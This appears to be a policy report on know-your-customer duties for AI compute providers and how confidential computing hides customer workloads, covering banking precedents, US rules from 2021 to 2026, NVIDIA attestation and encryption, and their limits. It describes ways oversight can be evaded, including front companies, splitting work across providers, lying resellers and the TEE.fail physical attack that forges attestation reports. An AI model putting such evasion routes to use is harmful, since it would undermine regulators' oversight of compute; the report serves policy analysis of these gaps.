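# Know-your-customer rules for large AI compute purchases and confidential computing

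## Background: renting AI compute and checking who rents it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI compute legally require companies that rent out large numbers of AI chips to establish who their customers are. Some rules also require them to establish what risk a customer poses and how much computing power it uses. Policymakers took the idea from banking. Confidential computing is a hardware technique that keeps a customer's code and data unreadable to the company that owns the machines, even while the machines are processing them. Governments that impose KYC duties want sellers to know more about their largest customers, but confidential computing, which some customers pay for, reduces what sellers can learn.

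"Compute" is the industry term for processing power. A compute provider rents out processing power in its data centers and is usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Its basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning servers, storage and networks on which the customer runs software it chooses. The customer's workload is the code, data and model it runs there. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on one workload together. Providers usually bill for AI clusters in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour, so a customer that rents 10,000 chips for 30 days pays for 7.2 million chip-hours.

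### Ways to obtain a large cluster

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how compute providers could help enforce AI regulation, estimates that a leading AI model needs thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips. For a large training run, the chips had to be in the same place. According to BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety, some developers buy chips in bulk and build data centers for them, but many find this impractical and rent chips instead.

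A developer that buys its own chips has no compute provider. The chip seller learns the buyer's name, the quantity and the delivery address, but learns little more once the chips are running. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can recall chips or control their end use after they are exported. Heim and colleagues propose extending oversight to companies that run large clusters for their own staff, so that a developer could not avoid oversight by describing its use as internal.

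A customer who leases a dedicated cluster rents a whole installation, usually for years. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay the British company Nscale $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*, citing Bloomberg, says that Nscale will equip the site with the chips and Anthropic will lease the capacity. A provider in this position negotiates directly with its customer and knows the size of the order before it installs anything. Flatkey (2026), a small provider of dedicated clusters, asks customers requesting a quote to state the number of chips, the region and the rental term.

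The public may learn much less than the provider does about who is renting AI compute. Corvex (2026), a US provider, announced a multi-year lease of NVIDIA chips and described the customer only as a leading AI company. Sharon AI of Australia has a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with an AI lab it has not named, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). That article covers "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, often to a few large customers.

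A developer can also rent ordinary cloud capacity by the hour, often on hardware shared with other customers. It may sign up with an online form and a credit card, and the provider may never speak to anyone at the company. The provider learns the name and billing address the customer enters, the IP addresses it logs in from, and every chip-hour it uses.

The remaining route is through a reseller, a company that buys compute from a provider and rents it to others. The provider bills the reseller and does not have to learn who the reseller's customers are. These chains can serve many customers. Edgevana (2026), a US infrastructure company, claims in its publicity that the platforms running on its systems serve more than 10,000 business customers, and that most of those customers' users never realize Edgevana is involved.

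The provider may itself lease its data center from another company. Giga Energy, a Texas developer, will own and operate a 60-megawatt data center and lease it to an AI cloud company, according to CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center*. The owner of the building, the company that rents out the chips and the company that uses them may be three different firms. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a US rule, since rescinded, that provided for different parties owning the data center, owning the computing equipment, guarding it and using it. A KYC duty has to fall on a party that deals with the user or can make another party disclose the user's name.

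Heim and colleagues listed what providers collect, drawing on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small companies. The table condenses their list.

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
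| Cluster measurements | Power consumption, traffic between computers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements on each computer | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not arise |

A know-your-customer check has to start from the customer's name, which is one of the easiest details to falsify. Customers have little means of changing the billing records, because the provider's own meters produce them.

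### How banks check their customers

In a KYC check, a bank identifies the customer, assesses the risk the customer poses, and then monitors the customer's transactions. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, enforces these duties in the United States. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four requirements rather than three because it separates identifying the customer from identifying the customer's owners.

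To identify a customer, the bank collects the customer's details and checks them. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force's copy of the international standard, requires the bank to use reliable and independent documents, data or information for this check. A company can hide its owners behind a signatory or a string of other companies, so the bank must also find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. Under US rules, the bank identifies every individual who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one individual who controls it. If three people own 60, 30 and 10 percent of a firm and a hired director runs it, the bank identifies the two larger owners and the director.

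US banks had to repeat the ownership check whenever a company opened another account. On February 13, 2026, FinCEN lifted that requirement. A bank must now check ownership when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures call for it.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, calls the result of the risk assessment a customer risk profile. The bank considers which products the customer uses, what type of customer it is and where it does business. The manual prescribes no fixed categories, and no single indicator necessarily decides the result. The information on the account form may be enough for a neighborhood bakery, but the bank may ask a riskier customer about its source of funds, financial statements, expected transaction volumes, and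 main customers and suppliers. Banks call this additional work enhanced due diligence.

The bank uses the profile to monitor the account, comparing the customer's actual transactions with those it would normally expect. If the bakery begins to receive large transfers from abroad, the bank investigates and reports any that appear suspicious to the government. FFIEC treats updating customer information as a response to events, such as a change of ownership or an unexplained change in activity, so the bank does not have to do it on a fixed schedule.

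According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money across accounts or days to stay below the threshold, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several compute providers. The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

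A bank carries out its customers' transactions itself and cannot send a payment without knowing the amount, the sender and the recipient. A compute provider, however, can run a customer's chips for years without knowing what they calculate, a difference that bears directly on confidential computing. Customer identification carries over from banking to compute fairly easily, but monitoring does so only to the extent that the provider can observe something relevant.

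### Why the idea moved to compute

From October 2022 onward, US export controls restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had advised that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies from restricted countries could therefore rent capacity abroad, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), until BIS acted against the practice in November 2026.

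Egan and Heim opposed an outright ban on such rentals in 2023, arguing that US cloud companies would lose business and Chinese customers would turn to suppliers outside US control. They also saw an advantage in renting out chips over exporting them, since a provider can limit a customer's capacity or cut the customer off at any time, which is impossible once chips have left the country. But a provider must know who its customers are to restrict the right ones, and at the time no US rule required it to verify their identities.

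The size of training runs was another reason to check who rents compute. Egan and Heim cite a 55-million-fold increase in training compute since 2010, and most developers could not build data centers to match. A government that wanted to know who was training the most capable models could therefore ask a small number of compute providers instead of relying largely on developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues noted that there were far fewer providers able to support such training than there were banks. They also pointed out that airlines already verify passengers' identities for governments.

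This second argument has lost some of its force since 2024, because new sellers keep entering the market. In July 2026 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would share revenue and support credit for AI cloud companies to help them obtain its hardware for customers who struggle to finance their own. International Business Times reported that by August, Anthropic had signed a $10 billion contract with Volta Infra Holdings, a company that had existed only since January. A regulator now has more providers to supervise, some with little experience of compliance work. A check on large customers would also miss some models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, because, as Egan and Heim acknowledged, those models need little compute.

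### What confidential computing is for

Confidential computing protects data while a rented server is processing it. A hospital, for example, might want an AI model to search its patients' scans for tumors but own no suitable chips. If it rents a server, ordinary encryption protects the scans on their way to the provider and on the provider's disks, but the server has to decrypt them for analysis, and someone who controls the machine could then read them. With confidential computing, the workload runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated and encrypted part of the chip or server. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed report stating which device and software are running. An AI lab that places a valuable model on another company's servers would want the same protection for its model. Providers don't usually inspect workloads anyway, so for many customers a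 technical barrier replaces the provider's promise not to look. Egan and Heim mentioned such services in 2023, and Corvex lists confidential computing among its products alongside dedicated clusters.

### Who, how much and what for

A KYC rule may require a provider to find out who the customer is, how much compute they use, or what they use it for and on whose behalf. The provider needs different evidence for each.

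A provider can identify a customer from company registers, identity documents and ownership records, all of which it can collect before the customer runs any programs. It can calculate how much compute the customer uses from the number of chips and the hours, which it needs for invoices anyway. But chip-hours don't show what the compute was used for. The 7.2 million chip-hours in the earlier example could have gone into one large training run, many small experiments or a finished model answering questions from the public.

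Providers have a harder time establishing what the compute is for. They can ask, but Egan and Heim warned that a customer's stated purpose is difficult to verify. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognize broad types of work, such as large-scale training, from measurements of the cluster. They did not think a provider could confirm details such as the kind of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. However, they expected that confidential computing might one day let customers prove such details themselves.

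The law already takes the purpose of computing into account. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). It also covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so whom a customer is working for can matter too. A reseller may be able to identify its clients from its contracts, but a customer that secretly runs a job for somebody else will not disclose this, and its own identity papers may be in order.

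A legal duty can require a provider to see the customer's workload only if it concerns what the compute is used for and for whom. Even then, a declaration or an outside measurement may be enough. Each duty therefore needs to be checked separately to see whether a provider can meet it without seeing what the customer runs.

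## What confidential computing hides from the provider

Confidential computing hides the contents of a workload. The provider can still see who rents the chips, how many they rent and for how long. It also has physical access to the machines, and researchers have used such access to defeat the protection.

### A confidential session from start to finish

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example rents a server to examine its patients' scans. The server contains a central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and general programs, and several graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips that do most of the calculation. The provider normally gives each customer a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. A control program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines on a server and can read everything in their memory, so anyone who controls it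 can read the scans.

In a confidential session, the CPU starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. Intel's version of this feature is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs need a CPU with one of these features to work confidentially.

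Encryption would not protect the hospital's data if someone had put a data-copying program in the virtual machine before it started. The hardware therefore computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the machine's initial memory contents and settings. Changing a single character of the software produces a different hash, so the hospital can check for tampering by comparing the hash with the one its approved software should produce.

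The hospital also needs to know that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software, firmware (the GPU's built-in control software) or the host system, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026). The GPU uses this key to sign a report about itself, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* says that without a secret in the hardware, cloud operators could easily imitate a TEE in software. The GPU also loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. In confidential mode, it blocks the CPU and neighboring GPUs from directly accessing a protected region of its memory.

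The CPU's measurements and the GPU's report together form the evidence for the attestation. To prevent the provider from reusing an old report, the hospital first sends a nonce, a random number it uses only once, and the hardware includes that number in the signed report. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes three checks on such a report:

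1. The signature must lead back to the chip maker's certificates.
2. The hash must match the software that the customer approved.
3. The nonce must be the one that the customer has just sent.

A genuine report from last month would pass the first two checks and fail the third. Customers can leave these checks to an attestation service. NVIDIA operates one that compares the evidence with a list of known-good values, and Intel operates another.

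So far the hospital has sent no readable data, though encrypted copies of the scans and the model may already be on the provider's disks. Once the checks succeed, a program that holds the decryption keys sends them directly into the protected memory, as NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* explains. The workload decrypts the scans there and starts analyzing them.

The scans then travel from the CPU to the GPU. One method uses a bounce buffer, an area of memory that other software on the server can read. The CPU encrypts each piece of data before placing it there, and the GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a newer method in which the two chips establish a secure channel and exchange data directly. Both chips and any switch between them must support this method.

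The attestation usually happens once, at startup, and shows which software the machine started with but not what that software did afterward. It also gives the provider little information about the workload, because the provider can't interpret a hash without knowing which program produces it. A customer could explain the hash and offer the report to a provider or regulator as evidence, but an ordinary confidential session doesn't require this. Bicakci, who wants to use attestation to audit AI-assisted decisions on research grants, warns that it can confirm that the approved model ran but not that the model made a good decision.

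The hospital no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with its data, but it does have to trust the chip makers. NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD design the hardware, issue the certificates and sign the firmware. If one of them made a serious mistake, the hospital could receive a valid report from an unsafe machine.

### What the provider can and cannot see

The table lists what a provider can and cannot see when a customer uses confidential computing correctly.

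| Hidden from the provider | Still visible to the provider |
|---|---|
| The customer's code | Account details and payment |
| Training data and other input data | Number and type of chips |
| Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Hours of use |
| Prompts, the requests that users send to a model | Power draw |
| Outputs | Volume of network traffic and stored data |

With confidential computing, a provider still has the records it keeps for billing and running the cluster. Power and traffic patterns may also indicate the general kind of work the customer is doing.

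The provider can still see network traffic even when it gives a customer the whole physical machine, an arrangement known as bare metal. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's newest large system, a separate processor running the provider's software controls all traffic to and from each computer. NVIDIA designed it so that customers cannot see or tamper with the network settings. The provider can therefore measure how much data enters and leaves a machine, but it cannot read data the customer has encrypted.

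Providers can depend less on detailed readings from inside the GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware, notes that the H100, NVIDIA's main Hopper chip, has counters for calculations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. These would help a provider understand a workload, but they could also leak information about it. Nertney and Mandakolathur list performance counters among the threats a confidential GPU must guard against, so a provider should not assume it can read them during a confidential session.

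The left-hand column applies only if the customer encrypts everything before it reaches the provider. If the hospital copies its scans unencrypted to an ordinary cloud disk, the provider can read them there, however secure the GPU is. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the technology does not cover network and storage security outside the protected hardware. It also does not cover flaws in the customer's own application, such as a badly designed hospital website that exposes patient records even though the model runs in a flawless TEE.

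Confidential computing also does not protect against attacks on availability. The provider supplies the electricity and the network connection, so it can switch off a workload even if it cannot read it. If the provider learns that a customer gave a false name or that the law forbids the sale, it can still close the account.

As the previous section noted, providers rarely inspect workloads, so confidential computing usually changes little for them. It matters when a provider has a reason to look, such as an abuse complaint or a court order. Some customers want protection in that situation, and *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* mentions customers who fear subpoenas in the countries where a cloud company operates. A provider that receives a subpoena can hand over the customer's name, invoices and usage records, but it can access the workload only in encrypted form.

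NVIDIA also describes a lack of trust among three parties. The model owner fears that the infrastructure provider will steal the model, the data owner fears that the model owner or the provider will misuse the data, and the provider cannot be sure that a customer's workload is free of malicious code. Encryption directly addresses the owners' fears. It doesn't give the provider any new information about the workload, so the provider has to protect itself by isolating the customer from the rest of the cluster.

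### From one GPU to a rack

The hospital may need only one GPU, but large AI models need many GPUs that exchange data constantly. A confidential session on several GPUs has to protect the connections between them as well as the chips. NVIDIA has extended the protection in stages.

| Hardware | Largest group in one protected environment | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard confidential mode | 1 GPU | None to protect |
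| Hopper H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and HGX B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted |

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, at first for one GPU at a time. It later added Protected PCIe mode, which places eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches connecting them inside one confidential virtual machine. To improve performance, NVIDIA left NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. Customers who use this mode have to take the complete eight-GPU system, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

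Blackwell GPUs contain dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software arrived later than the chips. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Someone replied that a coming release would support it, and the thread ends with a report of eight-GPU systems working on a newer driver. In March 2026 Corvex announced that it had completed and verified a production deployment on HGX B200 systems, with encryption between the GPUs and attestation of both the CPU and the GPUs. Corvex was describing its own product, but the announcement is consistent with NVIDIA's documentation, which lists support for up to eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and B300.

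NVIDIA also sells Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, which appear to lack full protection. These racks use NVIDIA's own Grace CPU instead of an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA's comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. However, a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, another thread on the developer forum, describes the lack of support as specific to a small desktop chip, which implies that the large Grace systems do have the feature. The comparison table is better evidence than a one-line forum reply, and it fits the requirement for an Intel or AMD CPU that Nertney and Mandakolathur set out. A customer planning to rent these racks should get a written answer before relying on the protection.

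NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. It combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* calls it the first platform to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across a whole rack. The rack encrypts traffic between CPUs and GPUs, among the GPUs, and to attached devices such as network cards. NVIDIA said in the announcement that it would be available in the second half of 2026, and by November described it as in full production, with manufacturers shipping systems.

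GPU confidential computing already supported work on multiple GPUs by April 2026, when Ansari, citing an earlier study, wrote that it did not and concluded that it suited single-GPU tasks. Nertney and Mandakolathur had described multi-GPU modes for both Hopper and Blackwell in August 2025, and Corvex had announced its eight-GPU deployment a month before Ansari's paper. Ansari's broader point, that the technology does not yet cover a whole frontier training run, has held up better.

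A large training run occupies many racks. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would fill 139 racks of 72. Google plans clusters of up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). Those would fill more than 1,100 racks. NVIDIA presents the technology as suitable for the world's largest models and mentions secure training among its uses, but it defines the protected environment as one rack. During training, the racks have to exchange intermediate results over a network outside this boundary.

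In principle, a customer could still train confidentially on many racks by treating each as a separate protected environment, but this would take far more work than turning on a feature in one server. The customer would have to attest every rack, distribute keys to all of them and encrypt the data sent between them. If a rack failed its checks after a repair, it would have to stay out of the run until the customer resolved the problem.

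### The cost in speed

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing retains up to 98 percent of normal performance, but its measurements in the July 2026 post are somewhat less favorable. Engineers ran Qwen 3.5, a large language model, on an HGX B300 system with the protection on and off, keeping everything else the same. They repeated the comparison with different prompt lengths and with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

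| Length of prompt and answer, in tokens | Smallest loss of throughput | Largest loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 8,192 and 1,024 | 1.0% | 3.6% |

Throughput is the number of tokens (the pieces of words a language model processes) that each GPU produces per second. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98 percent of unprotected throughput. With short prompts, the average loss was about 5 percent. A service that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection would need 1,081 at the largest measured loss and 1,010 at the smallest.

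NVIDIA attributes the losses to two causes. The CPU has to send each new piece of work to the GPU securely, which adds a delay that matters more when the pieces are small. Encryption also reduces how much data can pass between the CPU and the GPU each second. A workload that keeps its data on the GPU will lose less performance than one that constantly loads new data. NVIDIA also changed the surrounding software to reduce the losses, so a customer with an older version may see larger ones.

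The engineers tested inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. A performance loss of a few percent there is unlikely by itself to deter a hospital or a bank from using confidential computing. The results may not hold for training, in which GPUs exchange much more data with one another, often between racks. NVIDIA promises near-native performance for both kinds of work on the Vera Rubin rack, but an independent measurement on a large training run would be far more informative.

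### Who uses it for AI

Most current uses are inference services. The most prominent is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple is expanding it with NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud. NVIDIA claims that nobody, including the system's builders, can read users' conversations. Google can know that its customer is Apple and how much hardware Apple uses, but it cannot read the device owners' requests.

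Google offers similar protection for its own models. Customers can run a preview version of Gemini on their own premises, where their prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted, according to IT-Online. Fine-tuning, which is training an existing model a little further on specialized data, takes much less compute than training one from scratch. In its public cloud, Google is testing confidential virtual machines with a smaller Blackwell chip, the RTX PRO 6000. Microsoft Azure has a confidential inference service, and Anthropic has published a design for one, as Bicakci notes.

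Other companies use the technology to hide valuable models from the organizations that run the machines the models are on. Deepgram, which makes speech recognition software, works with the security company Fortanix to keep its models and customers' recordings encrypted in the customers' own data centers. Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect models on business customers' premises.

These and Apple's service are the customer stories that NVIDIA features, and all of them involve running finished models. Inference came first partly because a finished model often fits on one server or rack, which the hardware can protect as a unit. An inference service also handles other people's confidential data every day, so its operator can sell privacy to its users. A developer training a large model on a leased cluster may be satisfied with a contract and physical security.

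Training is nevertheless a plausible use. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* describes a medical model that learns from patient records inside a protected environment, so that nobody else can view or change the data. NVIDIA has also added a bare-metal version for AI labs that want full control of dedicated machines. The lab operates and verifies the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA promotes this version to developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, but says it is for deploying models securely.

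Several know-your-customer proposals target large training runs, the workloads for which confidential computing is least developed. Training may not lag behind inference for long, since the largest group of GPUs that confidential computing can protect together grew from eight to 72 in one hardware generation. Rules that take effect over several years should account for the possibility of hidden training as well as hidden inference.

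### The provider still has the machines

Confidential computing can stop an administrator at a keyboard from reading a customer's workload, but it is weaker against physical attacks. The provider owns the server, so its technicians can open it and attach equipment, and with enough time they could get at the workload.

Confidential computing has to protect the customer from people with physical access to the machine, including those who work for the provider. Hardware security was originally aimed at other opponents, such as game console owners who wanted to run copied games. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* explains that encrypting memory slows a machine only slightly if the aim is just to keep the contents secret. Detecting every attempt by someone with physical access to alter large amounts of memory, or replace them with older contents, adds more overhead. Chip designers therefore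 have a commercial reason to accept some risk of physical attack.

NVIDIA's Hopper systems show the same compromise. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose the unencrypted traffic between the eight GPUs. The reply confirmed that it could, but added that NVLink is proprietary and that an attacker might struggle to find equipment able to read it. That difficulty doesn't guarantee that the traffic stays private. The Blackwell generation removed this weakness by encrypting NVLink.

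In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a more serious attack, TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment, they extracted secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD server processors, including keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can forge a report that passes the customer's checks, and the customer may then send its data to an unprotected machine. The attack also affects confidential GPUs, because NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's protected environment as well as the GPU's own. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

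The vendors' reply matches their technical documentation but fits poorly with how companies market the technology. NVIDIA promises protection from the cloud provider's infrastructure, and a customer could easily take that to include the provider's technicians. The customer still depends on locks, cameras, staff vetting and the provider's honesty. The customer may also have to trust more people than it expects, because the company that rents out the chips may lease the building from another firm, whose staff can also reach the servers.

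Physical attacks are not a practical way for providers to comply with a legal duty to know what customers run. A provider would have to break into thousands of its own servers, probably in breach of its contracts. For ordinary compliance work, it is reasonable to assume that the provider cannot read a confidential workload, but a customer who fears a determined provider, or a government able to compel one, should not assume this.

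The weakness also affects anyone who wants to use attestation as proof, because a provider or customer with physical access to the hardware might be able to forge the report that a regulator relies on. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips. He argues that hardware for AI oversight should make tampering detectable afterward, but doesn't have to be impossible to break into. International nuclear inspectors apply the same standard to the facilities they monitor.

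## Identity rules for compute customers from 2021 to mid-2026

US identity rules for compute customers began as a measure against foreign hackers, and officials later added duties about AI. Between January 2021 and June 2026, the US government issued an executive order, a proposed regulation, an export rule and two sets of guidance that bear on who may rent AI chips. Providers can meet most of the identity duties in these documents without seeing what a customer runs. Duties are harder to meet when they concern the training of a large model, what happens to the model afterward, or a customer secretly working for someone else.

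### The executive order of January 2021

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), does not mention AI. It describes foreign hackers who rented servers from US companies, then switched to other servers and destroyed the evidence before investigators could obtain information through legal process. Foreign resellers made the hackers harder to trace.

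It also placed no duty directly on providers. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would have to keep records of:

- the person's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment, including card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets
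- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the person used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access

A provider can collect all of this for a customer whose workload runs inside a TEE. The customer supplies the first three items when it signs up. The provider gets the internet addresses from the customer's connections to its network, and encryption does not hide them because the network needs an address to deliver data. A customer can disguise its location by connecting through an intermediary server, with or without confidential computing.

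The order also called for regulations on "special measures", under which the Secretary could ban or restrict accounts from a country where many people use US servers for cyberattacks, or accounts held for a particular foreign person with a record of doing so. A provider can close an account without reading its workload. The order's definition of infrastructure as a service includes whole physical machines as well as virtual ones, so a customer that runs its own confidential environment on bare metal would still be subject to these measures.

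### Identifying foreign customers under the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department asked for public comments in September 2021, received 21, and published a proposed rule on January 29, 2024. The rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), would require every US provider to maintain a written customer identification program, with procedures for collecting customers' details, verifying the identities of foreign customers and keeping the records. US resellers would have the same duties as the companies whose services they sell. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would not count as US providers.

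The proposal largely kept the order's list of records. The department dropped the national identification number after commenters persuaded it that checking these numbers would be too burdensome and unnecessary. It added the places from which the customer would use the service and the names of the customer's beneficial owners. The ownership threshold is 25 percent, as in banking, but the proposal counts everyone who exercises substantial control over the company, while banking rules count only one such person.

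Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 10,000 chips from a US provider for 30 days and run its workload inside a TEE. Two founders own 60 and 30 percent of the company, an employee owns the rest, and a hired director runs it. The provider would collect details about the company, the founders and the director. It would then check those details against documents, other sources of information or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who these people were. The provider would normally do this before opening the account, when there is not yet a workload to see.

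The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that checking a new account would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39. That seems low for a company with owners in several countries. The bureau's estimate of the total cost ranged from about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year, largely because it did not know how many resellers the rule would cover. It counted 25 core providers and reached an upper limit of 1,837 firms by adding every telecommunications reseller in the country.

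Providers would have to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and providers would periodically check that customers' information was still accurate. The Singapore company could keep its workload encrypted during these checks, because a change of shareholders appears in company records.

If the provider could not verify a customer, its program would have to state when it would refuse or close the account. The provider could also let the customer use the account under restrictions or closer monitoring while the checks continued. Confidential computing would limit that monitoring to measurements taken from outside the protected environment, so a cautious provider could withhold confidential mode until it had verified the customer.

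The verification duty applied only to foreign customers, but a provider would have to collect enough information from every customer to tell who was foreign. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rules would not cover the account. This would give foreign buyers an incentive to use American front companies. The provider would have to exercise reasonable due diligence when a customer claimed to be American.

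### Detecting abuse as an alternative to checking identity

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it had a good system for preventing abuse of its servers. The system would have to look for "red flags" (patterns or activities that suggest a cyberattack). In deciding on an exemption, the Secretary would consider how well the provider detected and responded to red flags, whether it shared analysis with other providers, and whether it voluntarily gave forensic information to law enforcement.

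Confidential computing would make the exemption harder to use than the ordinary identity check. A provider can notice suspicious identity papers, unusual traffic from an account or a complaint from the victim of an attack, all possible red flags under the proposal. But it cannot search a confidential workload for attack software or give investigators a readable copy. A provider with many customers who use confidential computing might find it simpler to verify their identities than to persuade the government that it could detect what they were doing.

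Even providers that kept an identification program would have to describe, in an annual certification, their tools for detecting malicious activity. The proposal did not mandate any particular tool, so a provider could describe its monitoring of network traffic and its handling of complaints, neither of which requires access to the contents of a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Customers of foreign resellers

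A US provider would be allowed to work with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had an identification program that met essentially the same standards. The provider would submit information about that program to the Commerce Department every year and provide a copy within ten calendar days of a request. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not following its program, or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent cyberattacks, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem.

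Under this arrangement, the reseller identifies its own customers. The annual certification includes the number of customers and details of how the reseller is dealing with unverified accounts, but it need not list every customer's name. If the Singapore company rented its chips through a reseller in Malaysia, the US provider might know only that the reseller had an approved procedure. Investigators would have to get the company's name from the reseller.

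A TEE has little effect on this duty, which depends on the reseller's records and procedures. The weak point is that the reseller may lie. A US provider that could read the workload might find signs of the real user in file names or training data, but these would be a poor substitute for the reseller's records.

### The report on large training runs

Under the proposal, a provider would also have to tell the Commerce Department when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. That help could include finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing information, or choosing targets.

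The department planned to publish the technical threshold later and said it might include a minimum amount of training compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover all sufficiently large AI models. Without a threshold, providers could not tell how many customers they would have to report.

A provider would have 15 calendar days to file the report. A foreign reseller would have the same time to report to its US provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The table lists the report's main contents and where a provider could get them if the customer's workload ran inside a TEE.

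| Information in the report | Source for a confidential workload |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, owners, address and payment details | The provider's account records |
| Type of AI chip | The provider's own inventory |
| Expected start and end of training | The customer's statement, compared with the rental dates |
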